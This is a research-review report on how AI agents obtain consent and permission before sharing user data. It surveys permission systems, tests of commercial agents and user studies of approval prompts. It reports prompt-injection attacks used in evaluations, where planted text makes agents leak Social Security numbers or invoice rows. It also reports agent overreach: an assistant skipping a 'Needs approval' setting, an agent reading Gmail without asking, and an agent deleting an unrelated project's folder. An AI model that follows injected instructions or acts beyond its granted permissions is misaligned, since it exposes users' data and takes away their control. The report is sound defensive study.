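In Kadaboina's demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a data service's terms, which prohibited combining session data to profile customers' behaviour. When the agent then tried to request an analysis for that purpose, the software matched the request to the clause, recorded the reason and blocked the request. It allowed a second request, for general statistics. A new version of the terms or a change to the agent's model or tools requires a new ConsentRecord.

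Kadaboina's term for the result, "proof of adherence", is too strong because the agent itself reports whether it understood a clause. The paper acknowledges that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it. The records would still make the violation easier to establish afterwards. When a language model interprets the clauses, two runs can also produce different records from the same terms.

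Records like those of an agent accepting a service's terms would also be useful for disclosures, although an agent's acceptance is not a person's consent under the GDPR. The agent's software could store the exact notice the user saw, the version of the skill and the approved recipient. If an update added a new recipient, the software would see that it didn't match the record and ask the user again. This fits the Board's view that an old consent no longer holds once the processing has changed considerably. Such a check would have been valuable in July 2026, when an attacker altered skills that people had already installed, but it would work only if the software could detect the new recipient. That may have been difficult in this case, because the altered skills told agents to download a separate program that did the stealing.

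### Whether an agent can consent for a person

Whether an agent's click can count as the user's consent probably depends on how much the user has already decided. If a user tells the agent to send a report to Alex on Telegram, and the agent clicks a confirmation button on the way, it is only carrying out the user's decision. A standing instruction, such as one that lets PhotoCo receive holiday photographs for editing, is less certain. The Board discusses a comparable idea, in which people consent to websites through their browser settings. It would expect such settings to distinguish between purposes and name the controllers, so "accept whatever is necessary" would not be enough.

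The hardest case is an agent that encounters an unfamiliar service and accepts its data terms because the task can't continue otherwise. The user doesn't know who the controller is or why it wants the data, so the consent probably isn't informed, even if the agent read the terms carefully. The agent's understanding might count if the user had given it clear criteria to apply, but the 2020 guidelines don't consider agents.

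Kadaboina notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, an electronic agent can bind the person it acts for even if that person is unaware of the contract. A user could therefore be contractually bound by a service's terms without having given valid consent under the GDPR to what the service does with their data.

The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into contracts for a user by mistake or because of an attack. In its view, new relationships with outside services can be legitimate if the user isn't misled about who the other party is and the agent can't consent automatically without some kind of control. As one technical safeguard, it suggests that agents sign in to outside services with one-time tokens instead of the user's identity. An agent that clicked "accept" by mistake would then be less likely to give effective consent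 in the user's name.

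## How agents ask before data leaves

A clear notice protects the user only if the agent's software waits for an answer and then enforces it. The software can show a runtime prompt, which asks for approval just before the agent acts. It can also apply a standing rule, which the user set in advance to allow, block or ask about a class of actions. Many designs combine the two by saving the user's answer to a prompt as a standing rule. They differ in how much work they give the user and in how closely the agent's later actions match what the user decided.

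### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that let permissions differ from user to user. They argue that a single policy for everyone would often be wrong. For example, if a vendor allowed only recognised airlines to receive passport details, the policy would be too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too permissive for someone who never wants those details shared.

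In each system, the survey examines how the user states a permission, how the statement becomes a rule, and what enforces the rule.

Six systems accept permissions in ordinary language, and five offer a fixed list such as "always", "once" and "never". Another five don't ask for a permission at all and have a model predict one from the user's request and its context. The rest require more expertise. Three use security labels, two use structured rules, and one lets users write program code. (These numbers add up to 22 because one system, AC4A, offers both ordinary language and a list.)

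When a user picks a permission from a list, the choice is already a rule, but a request in ordinary language has to be interpreted. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can type that the agent may look at their July calendar, and a language model converts the sentence into a formal permission. The user can review the permission and correct any misreading before the software adds it.

To enforce a rule, 12 of the systems use ordinary software that compares each action with it. This check is deterministic, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. Others use a language model to judge each action or to write the code that checks it. A model can make mistakes, and malicious text in the data it reads can influence its decision.

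Michael and Roesner identify three goals that recur across the 21 systems they survey: little effort for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. About half the systems support any given goal, but the survey concludes that none fully achieves all three. AC4A and Prudentia come closest, but AC4A doesn't define its rules formally enough and Prudentia asks the user too often.

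That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because another system, FORGE, appears in the survey's lists for all three goals. However, FORGE uses a language model to turn the user's words into rules. If a rule doesn't match what the user meant, the software will still enforce it reliably.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Revocation also may not work as the user expects. In AC4A, for example, two permissions can cover the same data, so removing one doesn't necessarily end the agent's access.

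### What five commercial agents did

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment and, where possible, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They then requested tasks under each permission setting, revoked the access and tried again.

| Agent | How the user controlled it | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
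| Claude, chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | A model sometimes approved actions marked "Needs approval" without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer | Prompts for access to folders and for deletions | Users could not revoke a permission within the session that held it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that needed permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
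| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It accessed Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional review by a model | The review covered every tool in a session or none |

In the silent approval case, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set draft creation to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

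This was not a leak, because a draft stays in the user's account. The inference was also reasonable, since the user had asked for the draft. But someone who chose "Needs approval" would expect to decide for themselves, and the only way to turn off the model's review was to disable the tool.

A new Cowork session started without the permissions from earlier ones, but reopening an old session restored whatever the user had granted there. The researchers found that such a permission could be permanently removed only through the operating system's own controls, if it had any, or by uninstalling the app. Cowork creates a separate environment for each session, but Anthropic explains that this isolation doesn't change what Claude can do through access the user has already granted.

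In Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude decides for the user, reviewing actions for safety before they run. According to Anthropic's more recent documentation, this review skips connector tools (tools from a linked outside service) that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. The June version of the page did not mention that any tools skip the review. A tool that sends data out may not count as destructive, so if it is set to "Always allow", it could exfiltrate data without this review.

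Anthropic's August documentation still lists the three choices for connectors, and says an organisation can set limits its members can't override. But the meaning of these choices depends on the mode. Hartherz, in *Claude*, a developer's guide to setting up read-only access, points out that "Needs approval" amounts to permission when auto mode is on.

In a newer design for shared channels, Claude asks permission once, when a task first needs the user's connectors. According to Anthropic's September documentation, choosing "Allow" lets Claude use them as the task requires, but Claude checks again before posting anything that looks sensitive. A second prompt is sensible here because posting is when data reaches other people, but it appears only if Claude recognises the content as sensitive.

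### GAAP: asking about each new disclosure

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), which is designed to treat all the data an agent retrieves as private instead of relying on a model to recognise sensitive data. Each permission allows or denies sharing one data item with one outside party, such as "feedback.txt" with a colleague's email address.

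Suppose a teacher asks an agent to email feedback.txt to a colleague:

1. The model writes a short program that reads the file, looks up the colleague's address and sends the email. GAAP runs the program itself, so the model doesn't need to see the file's contents.
2. When the program reads the file, GAAP marks the contents with the file's name. Nobody has to decide first whether they are sensitive.
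3. GAAP uses taint tracking to carry the mark to every later step that uses the contents.
4. When the program tries to send the email, GAAP intercepts the call. A description of the email tool, written in advance, identifies the address in the "to" field as the recipient. GAAP then checks its database for a permission covering this file and this address.
5. If it finds none, it pauses the program and asks the teacher whether to send the contents of feedback.txt to that address.
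6. GAAP saves the answer, unless the teacher allowed the transfer "just once". The next time the agent tries to send the same file to the same colleague, GAAP applies the saved answer without asking. A different file or recipient would lead to a new prompt, and the teacher can revoke the permission at any time.

In step 3, GAAP also marks steps that contain no private data but depend on it. For example, a malicious instruction might tell the agent to call one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not. Neither call would contain medical data, but an attacker who could see which call the agent made would learn whether the user has diabetes.

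GAAP also keeps a log of what it has disclosed, in case the data comes back in another form. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight, and the user later asks it to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in its log and marks the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number, so the user doesn't have to remember what data the airline was given.

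GAAP also treats the model's provider as an outside party, so it asks the user before showing private data to the model. It is the only one of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey that guards against the provider. It doesn't protect anything the user types into a request, so it relies on users writing "given my age" instead of stating their age.

### How well GAAP works and what it costs

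Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks with seven kinds of malicious instruction, such as one to put the user's Social Security number at the start of every email. GAAP blocked every attack, while all seven kinds succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five kinds succeeded against an agent that used a language model as a judge, and five succeeded against Conseca, an earlier system in which an isolated model writes a policy for the agent's tool calls.

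The comparison favours GAAP in that three of the seven attacks placed the malicious text in the user's own conversation, a situation GAAP was specifically designed for. The team also prepared most answers to the permission prompts in advance. The result is therefore strong evidence that GAAP enforces the user's answers, but not that real users would give good ones, and a user who approved every prompt would get no protection.

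GAAP slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. It matched the unprotected agent on one public benchmark, AgentDojo, and did 10% worse on another, AgentDyn, assuming the user approved every disclosure. Some failures occurred because the model had to write its program before it saw the data. In one shopping task, the program included an instruction never to attempt the checkout twice. The shop asked for a one-time code and another attempt, so the agent never finished the purchase.

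On the two public benchmarks, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. The model cost about 51 cents per task instead of 18. Much of the difference comes from planning for situations that never arise.

GAAP also interrupts the user fairly often. Over 100 tasks, it averaged 1.5 requests per task, compared with 0.2 for Conseca. Without saved answers, GAAP would have averaged 3.8. One task needed 57 requests without saved answers and 7 with them. Saved answers may help less in everyday use, because 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20 and probably involved much of the same data and many of the same recipients.

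A more basic limitation for third-party skills is that GAAP controls only calls to MCP servers. A skill's script can bypass these, so a sandbox would also have to block every other route to the network. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for personal assistants rather than coding agents, which run improvised scripts on the user's machine.

### ConLeash: reusing an approval within limits

ConLeash saves approvals too, but each one can cover a range of similar actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a replacement for the "Always allow" button, which usually approves every use of a tool. In the paper's example, a user who clicks "Always allow" when a file-search tool searches a sales folder also allows it to search the rest of the disk.

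ConLeash describes each call by four properties, which together form a boundary:

φ = ⟨*l*ᵢ, *l*ₒ, τ, *E*⟩

Here *l*ᵢ is where the data comes from, *l*ₒ is where it goes, τ is whether it is sensitive, and *E* is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call φ falls within an approved boundary φ′ if every property does:

φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ (*l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′) ∧ (*l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊆ τ′) ∧ (*E* ⊆ *E*′)

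For locations, the symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". A file is narrower than its folder, and a folder is narrower than the whole disk. ConLeash lets a call run if it stays within the boundary and otherwise asks the user.

Suppose the user asks the agent a question about a product, and the agent needs to find the price. ConLeash lets the user allow searches of either the current file or the whole folder /project/sales/. The user chooses the folder. The table shows two later searches, assuming neither involves files marked as sensitive.

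| | Approved boundary | Safe reuse | Unsafe reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the data comes from | /project/sales/ | /project/sales/prices/ | /home/ |
| Where it goes | The agent's context | The agent's context | The agent's context |
| Effect | Read | Read | Read |
| Result | | Runs without a prompt | New prompt |

Both later searches use the tool the user approved, so a plain "Always allow" would let both run. Only the location shows that the second goes beyond the user's decision.

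Users can also set rules that later approvals don't override. In the paper's example, the user says at the start never to send files outside /project/ to external recipients. Even if the user approves the search of /home/, the agent can't compress a sensitive file from there and email it, because ConLeash tracks the file through compression and blocks the email.

### How accurate ConLeash is

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the acceptable calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. The researchers had derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the test measures how accurately the software follows its design, not whether users would draw the boundaries in the same places.

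A more realistic test used 50 real sessions from six software developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had approved earlier, again by ConLeash's definition. ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%), a plain "Always allow" caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught 6.

Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and most of the 291 were ordinary actions in an unexpected place, so its low figure doesn't mean that it failed at its intended task. In one session, the agent had been working on project A and then deleted a folder in project B, which auto mode approved as a local file operation.

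Because ConLeash detects so many calls, it interrupts users often. It caught 278 calls in 50 sessions, which means an average of between five and six prompts per session, not counting any false alarms.

Another weakness is that a language model has to classify each call before ordinary software can compare it with the approved boundaries. If the model misclassifies a call, ConLeash may allow it by mistake or ask the user unnecessarily. Classification also takes 4.69 seconds per call, which would be noticeable in a task with dozens of calls. The paper's headline figure of 8.2 milliseconds covers only the comparison. Li and colleagues suggest classifying calls in advance and reusing the results.

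### The study with 16 people

Li and colleagues then asked 16 people to use ConLeash and a conventional prompt with the options "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". In some tasks, the agent did more than the user asked. For example, when a participant asked it to email a project update to a team at one company, it also sent confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Each choice in ConLeash applied only within a boundary, so the higher rate is less concerning than it would normally be. Saved approvals let 41.9% of the tool calls run without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

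Participants also wrote 48 rules of their own, and ConLeash correctly converted and enforced 45. It failed on rules that were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". A person would probably understand that rule, but the software needs the rule to specify which files count as photos and which actions count as touching them.

The study offers encouraging evidence that ConLeash is convenient, but weaker evidence that it protects users. It had only 16 participants, and one of the researchers moderated every session, which may have made participants more favourable. The behavioural results also mostly describe which buttons people chose. To establish that ConLeash reduces leaks, the researchers would need to compare how many harmful transfers people approved with each interface. Better options are also of limited use to people who don't read them, and only 3 of the 16 participants said before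 the study that they read permission prompts carefully.

### When a rule from one case doesn't fit the next

Any permission design that saves a user's answers assumes the user would decide the same way again. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system to test such assumptions. They compared six permission designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts.

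User input could make the agent considerably safer, and help from a model could reduce the effort involved. But the results also depended on how the simulated users behaved, including whether they tired of prompts, and no design was best in every situation.

One of the six designs turns a single decision into a broader rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that the Janus tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. The paper itself compares three designs in a study of 113 people.

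In an example from Janus, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent has to decide whether to forward them. Brigham and colleagues point out that the sender may not be a relative, and that perhaps only the user can tell. Suppose the user recognises a cousin and approves. If the software saves "share reunion details with this address", the rule will probably remain suitable. If it saves "share reunion details with relatives who ask", a stranger who claims to be a relative may receive them too.

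Narrow rules are safer but lead to more prompts, since each new recipient requires a new decision. ConLeash lets users choose how broad a rule should be, which is better than having a model choose silently. But users must still guess which cases will come up later, so they need a way to undo a rule. Michael and Roesner found two systems that update their rules from users' decisions but give users no way to prevent or reverse the update.

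Even a narrow rule can become unsuitable if the file it covers changes. GAAP's saved permissions identify files by name. If a teacher lets a colleague receive feedback.txt and later adds confidential comments to it, GAAP would send that colleague the new version without asking. Choosing "Just once" avoids this, but the user is then asked again each time.

### Naming the data and the recipient

The choice of what to save also affects what a prompt should include. Many commercial products organise permissions by tool. For instance, the business-software company Rentman offers a connector for Claude with 55 tools, and the user can allow, block or require approval for each one. These settings help prevent an agent from changing records, but a permission for a tool doesn't specify who will receive the data.

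Compare three prompts for the same email:

| Prompt | What the user learns | What a saved "yes" would naturally cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow send_email? | The agent wants to send an email | Any email to anyone |
| Allow send_email with these parameters? (followed by the address, subject and full text) | The recipient and the text, but not where the text came from | This exact email, or any email if the software saves only the tool |
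| Send the contents of feedback.txt to user@example.com? | The origin of the data and the recipient | This file to this address |

A prompt that shows all the parameters leaves the user to find the important facts in them. Yan notes that tools' technical names don't express consequences such as spending money or publishing information. The parameters also don't show where the data came from. If an agent paraphrased a confidential contract in an email, the user might not recognise it, but a prompt based on taint tracking could still identify the contract as the source.

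People's preferences also depend on which data goes to which recipient. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 people in the United States about a future personal assistant. Participants decided whether particular apps should receive particular data. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no and request to be asked again. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the same person would often approve a type of data, such as location, for one app but not for another. A prompt that asked about location without naming the app would make people give one answer for cases they judge differently.

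Wu, Yang and colleagues propose predicting some of these answers from a user's earlier ones. That would mean fewer prompts, but a wrong prediction could let the agent send data the user would have kept private. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that GAAP would lose its deterministic guarantee if it used predictions in place of users' decisions.

To write a specific permission prompt, the software needs information about what each tool does with its inputs. GAAP gets this from tool descriptions, which take minutes to write for each server. Without them, it would have to ask the user whether to share "all filesystem contents with all entities of the email server", a request that Stanley and colleagues call unreasonable. They hope volunteers will maintain a public library of descriptions that others can check. These checks are essential because a malicious service could hide a recipient by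 supplying a false description.

A prompt that names a file may not show the user what the file contains. In the earlier example, where an auditor needed only a payment date, GAAP might prompt the user to approve sending the auditor the transaction log. Approving this would also disclose the card number and its security code. A better prompt would list the sensitive fields, or the software could remove them first. GAAP's prompt also omits the purpose, which the user must know for consent to be informed under the GDPR. A saved answer would apply even if the agent later sent the same data for a different purpose.

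## What experiments show about users' decisions

Prompts and saved rules protect users' data only if users refuse the transfers they don't want, and in experiments they often approved such transfers. Depending on the design, participants approved between 24% and 67% of the requests that broke a stated restriction or went beyond the task. Neither reducing the number of prompts nor letting people write their own rules helped. Better information about the action probably helped, though the evidence comes mainly from one small experiment.

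### Approving each action or setting rules first

In August 2026, Yan asked 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond the request ("overreach") and included reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

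Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approving each action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** 44 people decided only the 10 actions that a language model had referred to them, which included all seven overreach actions. The other eight ran automatically.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

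| | Approving each action | Model review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of all overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. This means standing rules let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People allowed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

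The rules did badly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The clearest case is private information, where both actions were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without affecting the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". The next table shows the approvals at the prompts.

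| | Approving each action | Model review | Standing rule of "ask" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The last column overstates the problem because it leaves out people who had chosen "never" and would presumably have refused. Across all 35 people in the group, the assistant read private messages for 19 (54%) and bank transactions for 17 (49%). Both figures are still well above 35%.

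Yan's data don't show why people with "ask" rules approved actions so often. They may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, or the actions may have seemed more useful in context. Some people changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" but an "ask" rule later led to a prompt about the action, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants also reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a design protects them.

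The study has several weaknesses. Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them used standing rules. The session was a simulation of about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages involved.

Yan was also the sole author and decided which actions counted as overreach. One was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call, perhaps because they found it helpful. Without it, the approval rates at prompts are 32% for approving each action and 61% for standing rules, so the main result doesn't depend on that call.

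### How choices vary with data, recipient and task

Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed 203 people specifically about data sharing. Participants first picked the tools and data that a request needed, then decided whether an imaginary assistant should share each item and whether their answer should also apply in future.

Participants' choices varied widely with the subject of the task. They chose "always share" for 56% of decisions about entertainment but 22% of those about finance. Choices also varied by app within the same kind of task. For travel, participants chose "always share" 44% of the time for a calendar and 18% for a cloud drive. The data probably explains that gap as much as the app does, because the cloud drive held passport scans and visa records.

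People were most careful with data they knew to be sensitive. They withheld their Social Security number in 46% of the cases where the task required it. They overshared the name of an online workspace 89% of the time, probably because they couldn't tell whether the task needed it.

In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. Participants shared this data 78% of the time when they had wrongly judged it necessary, and 38% of the time when they had recognised it as unnecessary. A prompt that identifies unnecessary data might therefore prevent a lot of over-exposure. But the researchers did not test such a prompt, and people who spot unnecessary data may be more careful in general.

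Everyday users may share more than the participants did, because Wu and colleagues opened the survey with questions about privacy and warned participants at every permission decision that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. But the data was imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by sharing it.

A choice counted as appropriate if the participant shared data that the researchers had listed as necessary or withheld data that they had not. No participant chose appropriately every time, and only 19% did so for at least 90% of the data types. Some refusals counted as inappropriate may have been sensible, since a person can decide that using a service isn't worth sharing their passport number.

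### Predicting what a person would choose

Wu and colleagues built a predictor to reduce the number of prompts people see. It gives a language model a person's background and earlier decisions, along with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

The test behind that figure included only "always" and "never" answers, and 69% of these were "always", so a program that approved everything would have scored 69%. The predictor scored slightly lower, 66.9%, when it had none of the person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% when it had decisions from one to four earlier requests. The test left out answers that applied to one occasion only, which are probably the hardest to predict and made up more than half of the survey's decisions about necessary data.

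Wrongly sharing data also has different consequences from wrongly withholding it. The predictor would have shared about 15% of the items that people never wanted to share. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it could handle only about a quarter of the requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

*PrivacySIM* tested whether a profile could replace a person's earlier decisions as a basis for predicting their answers to questions about sharing data. It used data from 1,000 people in five studies, including 200 from Wu and colleagues' survey. Nine language models made predictions from profiles containing information such as each person's experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% without a profile.

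The 40.4% is not directly comparable with the 85.1%, because most of the questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. Even so, a gain of four points is small. On average, stated attitudes predicted users' decisions less well than experience with AI did, apparently because many people who worry about privacy share their data anyway. A setup question such as "How much do you care about privacy?" would therefore be a weak basis for deciding what an agent may send.

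Predicting participants' choices perfectly would not solve the problem in Yan's study either, because the predictor would approve the same overreach they did.

### When an AI does the sharing

People may also judge a message differently when an agent sends it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, showed 169 people scenarios in which someone shares private information, such as telling a mutual friend about a partner violence survivor's new routine. For some participants, the sender wrote the message, and for others, the sender's AI agent wrote and sent it automatically. Each participant took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about.

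Participants judged nine versions of each message, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. In the example, the vaguest version mentioned only that a friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version included her name, the name of the organisation whose meeting she had attended, and the fact that she jogs at the park every morning.

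Using an AI made people less tolerant of identifying details, but the researchers did not find that it lowered acceptance overall. In a follow-up analysis, recipients' acceptance of fully identifying messages fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when senders shared their own information and by 13 to 15 points when they shared someone else's. Recipients' acceptance of detailed messages about other people rose by 14 to 16 points if the messages did not identify anyone.

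An agent therefore shouldn't assume that it may send whatever its user would have told a friend in person. A prompt could offer to send the message without the name, which would often address the user's objection better than a choice between "allow" and "deny". No single default would suit everyone, since two people judging the same scenario in the same role agreed, on average, on only 59% of the versions.

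Guo and colleagues chose scenarios that violate privacy norms and had participants judge prepared messages, so the percentages don't apply to everyday messages. The scenarios also concerned communication between people, and users may well feel differently about a skill that uploads data to a company's server.

### Whether consent fatigue explains the approvals

Consent fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to permission requests as they multiply, until approving them becomes a habit. It is a common explanation for careless approvals, and there are many signs of it. In the ConLeash study, 13 of the 16 participants told Li and colleagues that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of the 290 user reports it analyzes to automatic approval. Some users had switched off prompts altogether because they would otherwise have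 had to answer hundreds in a session.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. This is a problem for any software that learns from a user's decisions. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule, such as one for a single recipient, and asking the user to confirm it before it takes effect.

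Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax's report on Anthropic's results. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

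The fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% is consistent with consent fatigue. But the testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the commands. Anthropic published its comparison to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

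In Yan's results, people who saw fewer prompts didn't refuse a larger share of the overreach, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the main problem. People who approved each action saw 18 prompts and refused 60% of the overreach. People with model review saw 10 prompts and refused 54%, a difference that may be due to chance. People with standing rules saw about 11 prompts and refused only 33% of the overreach that reached them.

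Model review is the best test of whether routine prompts dull people's attention. The model removed only routine prompts, so everyone in that group saw the same seven overreach prompts as the people asked to approve each action, and seven of the ten remaining prompts deserved a refusal. If routine prompts had been dulling people's attention, removing them should have helped people refuse the overreach prompts.

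Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's study doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help over months of use. It is still good evidence that cutting prompts is not enough, because many participants approved overreach even when shown a short, plain description of it.

### Showing people where the data came from

The closest experiment to a test of data-flow disclosure kept the number of prompts the same and changed their content. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent fill a file, report.csv, with the individual invoice rows, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the file name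 looks ordinary and the user has approved the recipient.

The researchers split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
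| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The screen did not label the transfer as a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the instructions.

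Participants made far fewer harmful approvals when they saw more information, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the data's origin, because the third screen added the history and the user's instructions at the same time. A real user would often remember having asked for totals only, whereas participants with the first two screens were not shown that restriction. It is also uncertain whether organising the facts helped. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

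The linked version did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The small loss of legitimate approvals matters more in everyday use, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and the approval rates stayed the same, the best screen would stop about 3 more harmful requests than the short description and block about 58 more legitimate ones. The rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a harmful request may stop looking for one. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they recommend varying the share of harmful requests in future studies.

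More detail can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants relied on an agent's steps to check its work, but a process that looked reasonable could give them false confidence. Hossain and colleagues note that users of their own design might similarly trust a wrong summary of where data came from, but their experiment included no wrong summaries. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations, so some harmful requests would reach the user without an accurate warning.

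Direct warnings also have limits. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which software warned people when an agent's message might leak private information. The warnings were rarely wrong, but the software missed about 16% of the disclosures. Between 61% and 69% of participants correctly perceived whether private information had leaked, depending on how independently the agent acted.

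### The missing experiment on skills

No published experiment appears to have shown people the actual data flows of a third-party skill and measured whether they refuse the harmful ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a large study of security flaws in skills, leaves user studies of how people assess trust to future work. *Beyond Maliciousness* describes the exposure that comes with installing a skill as "largely invisible at the point of decision".

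Existing studies can partly substitute for that experiment. Hossain and colleagues' results make it likely that people refuse harmful transfers more often when a prompt connects the data to its origin and to their own instructions. Yan's results suggest that with a clear description alone, users will still approve unrequested access in many cases. Wu and colleagues' survey gives a reason to state whether the task needs the data.

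But these studies don't cover the decision to install a skill, when the user may not have a task in mind and the publisher's description is the main source of information. They also don't test whether a plausible excuse from a dishonest publisher would cancel the benefit of an accurate notice. In the invoice example, the user already knew the auditor who received the data, but a skill may send data to a company the user doesn't recognize.

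Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. They could record what real skills send in a sandbox, then show some participants a vague notice about network access and others a specific one that names the data, the recipient and the purpose. Harmful transfers would have to be rare, and some notices should be wrong. The researchers would need to count both the harmful transfers people refused and the useful ones they allowed, because a notice that frightened people into refusing everything would stop every harmful transfer.
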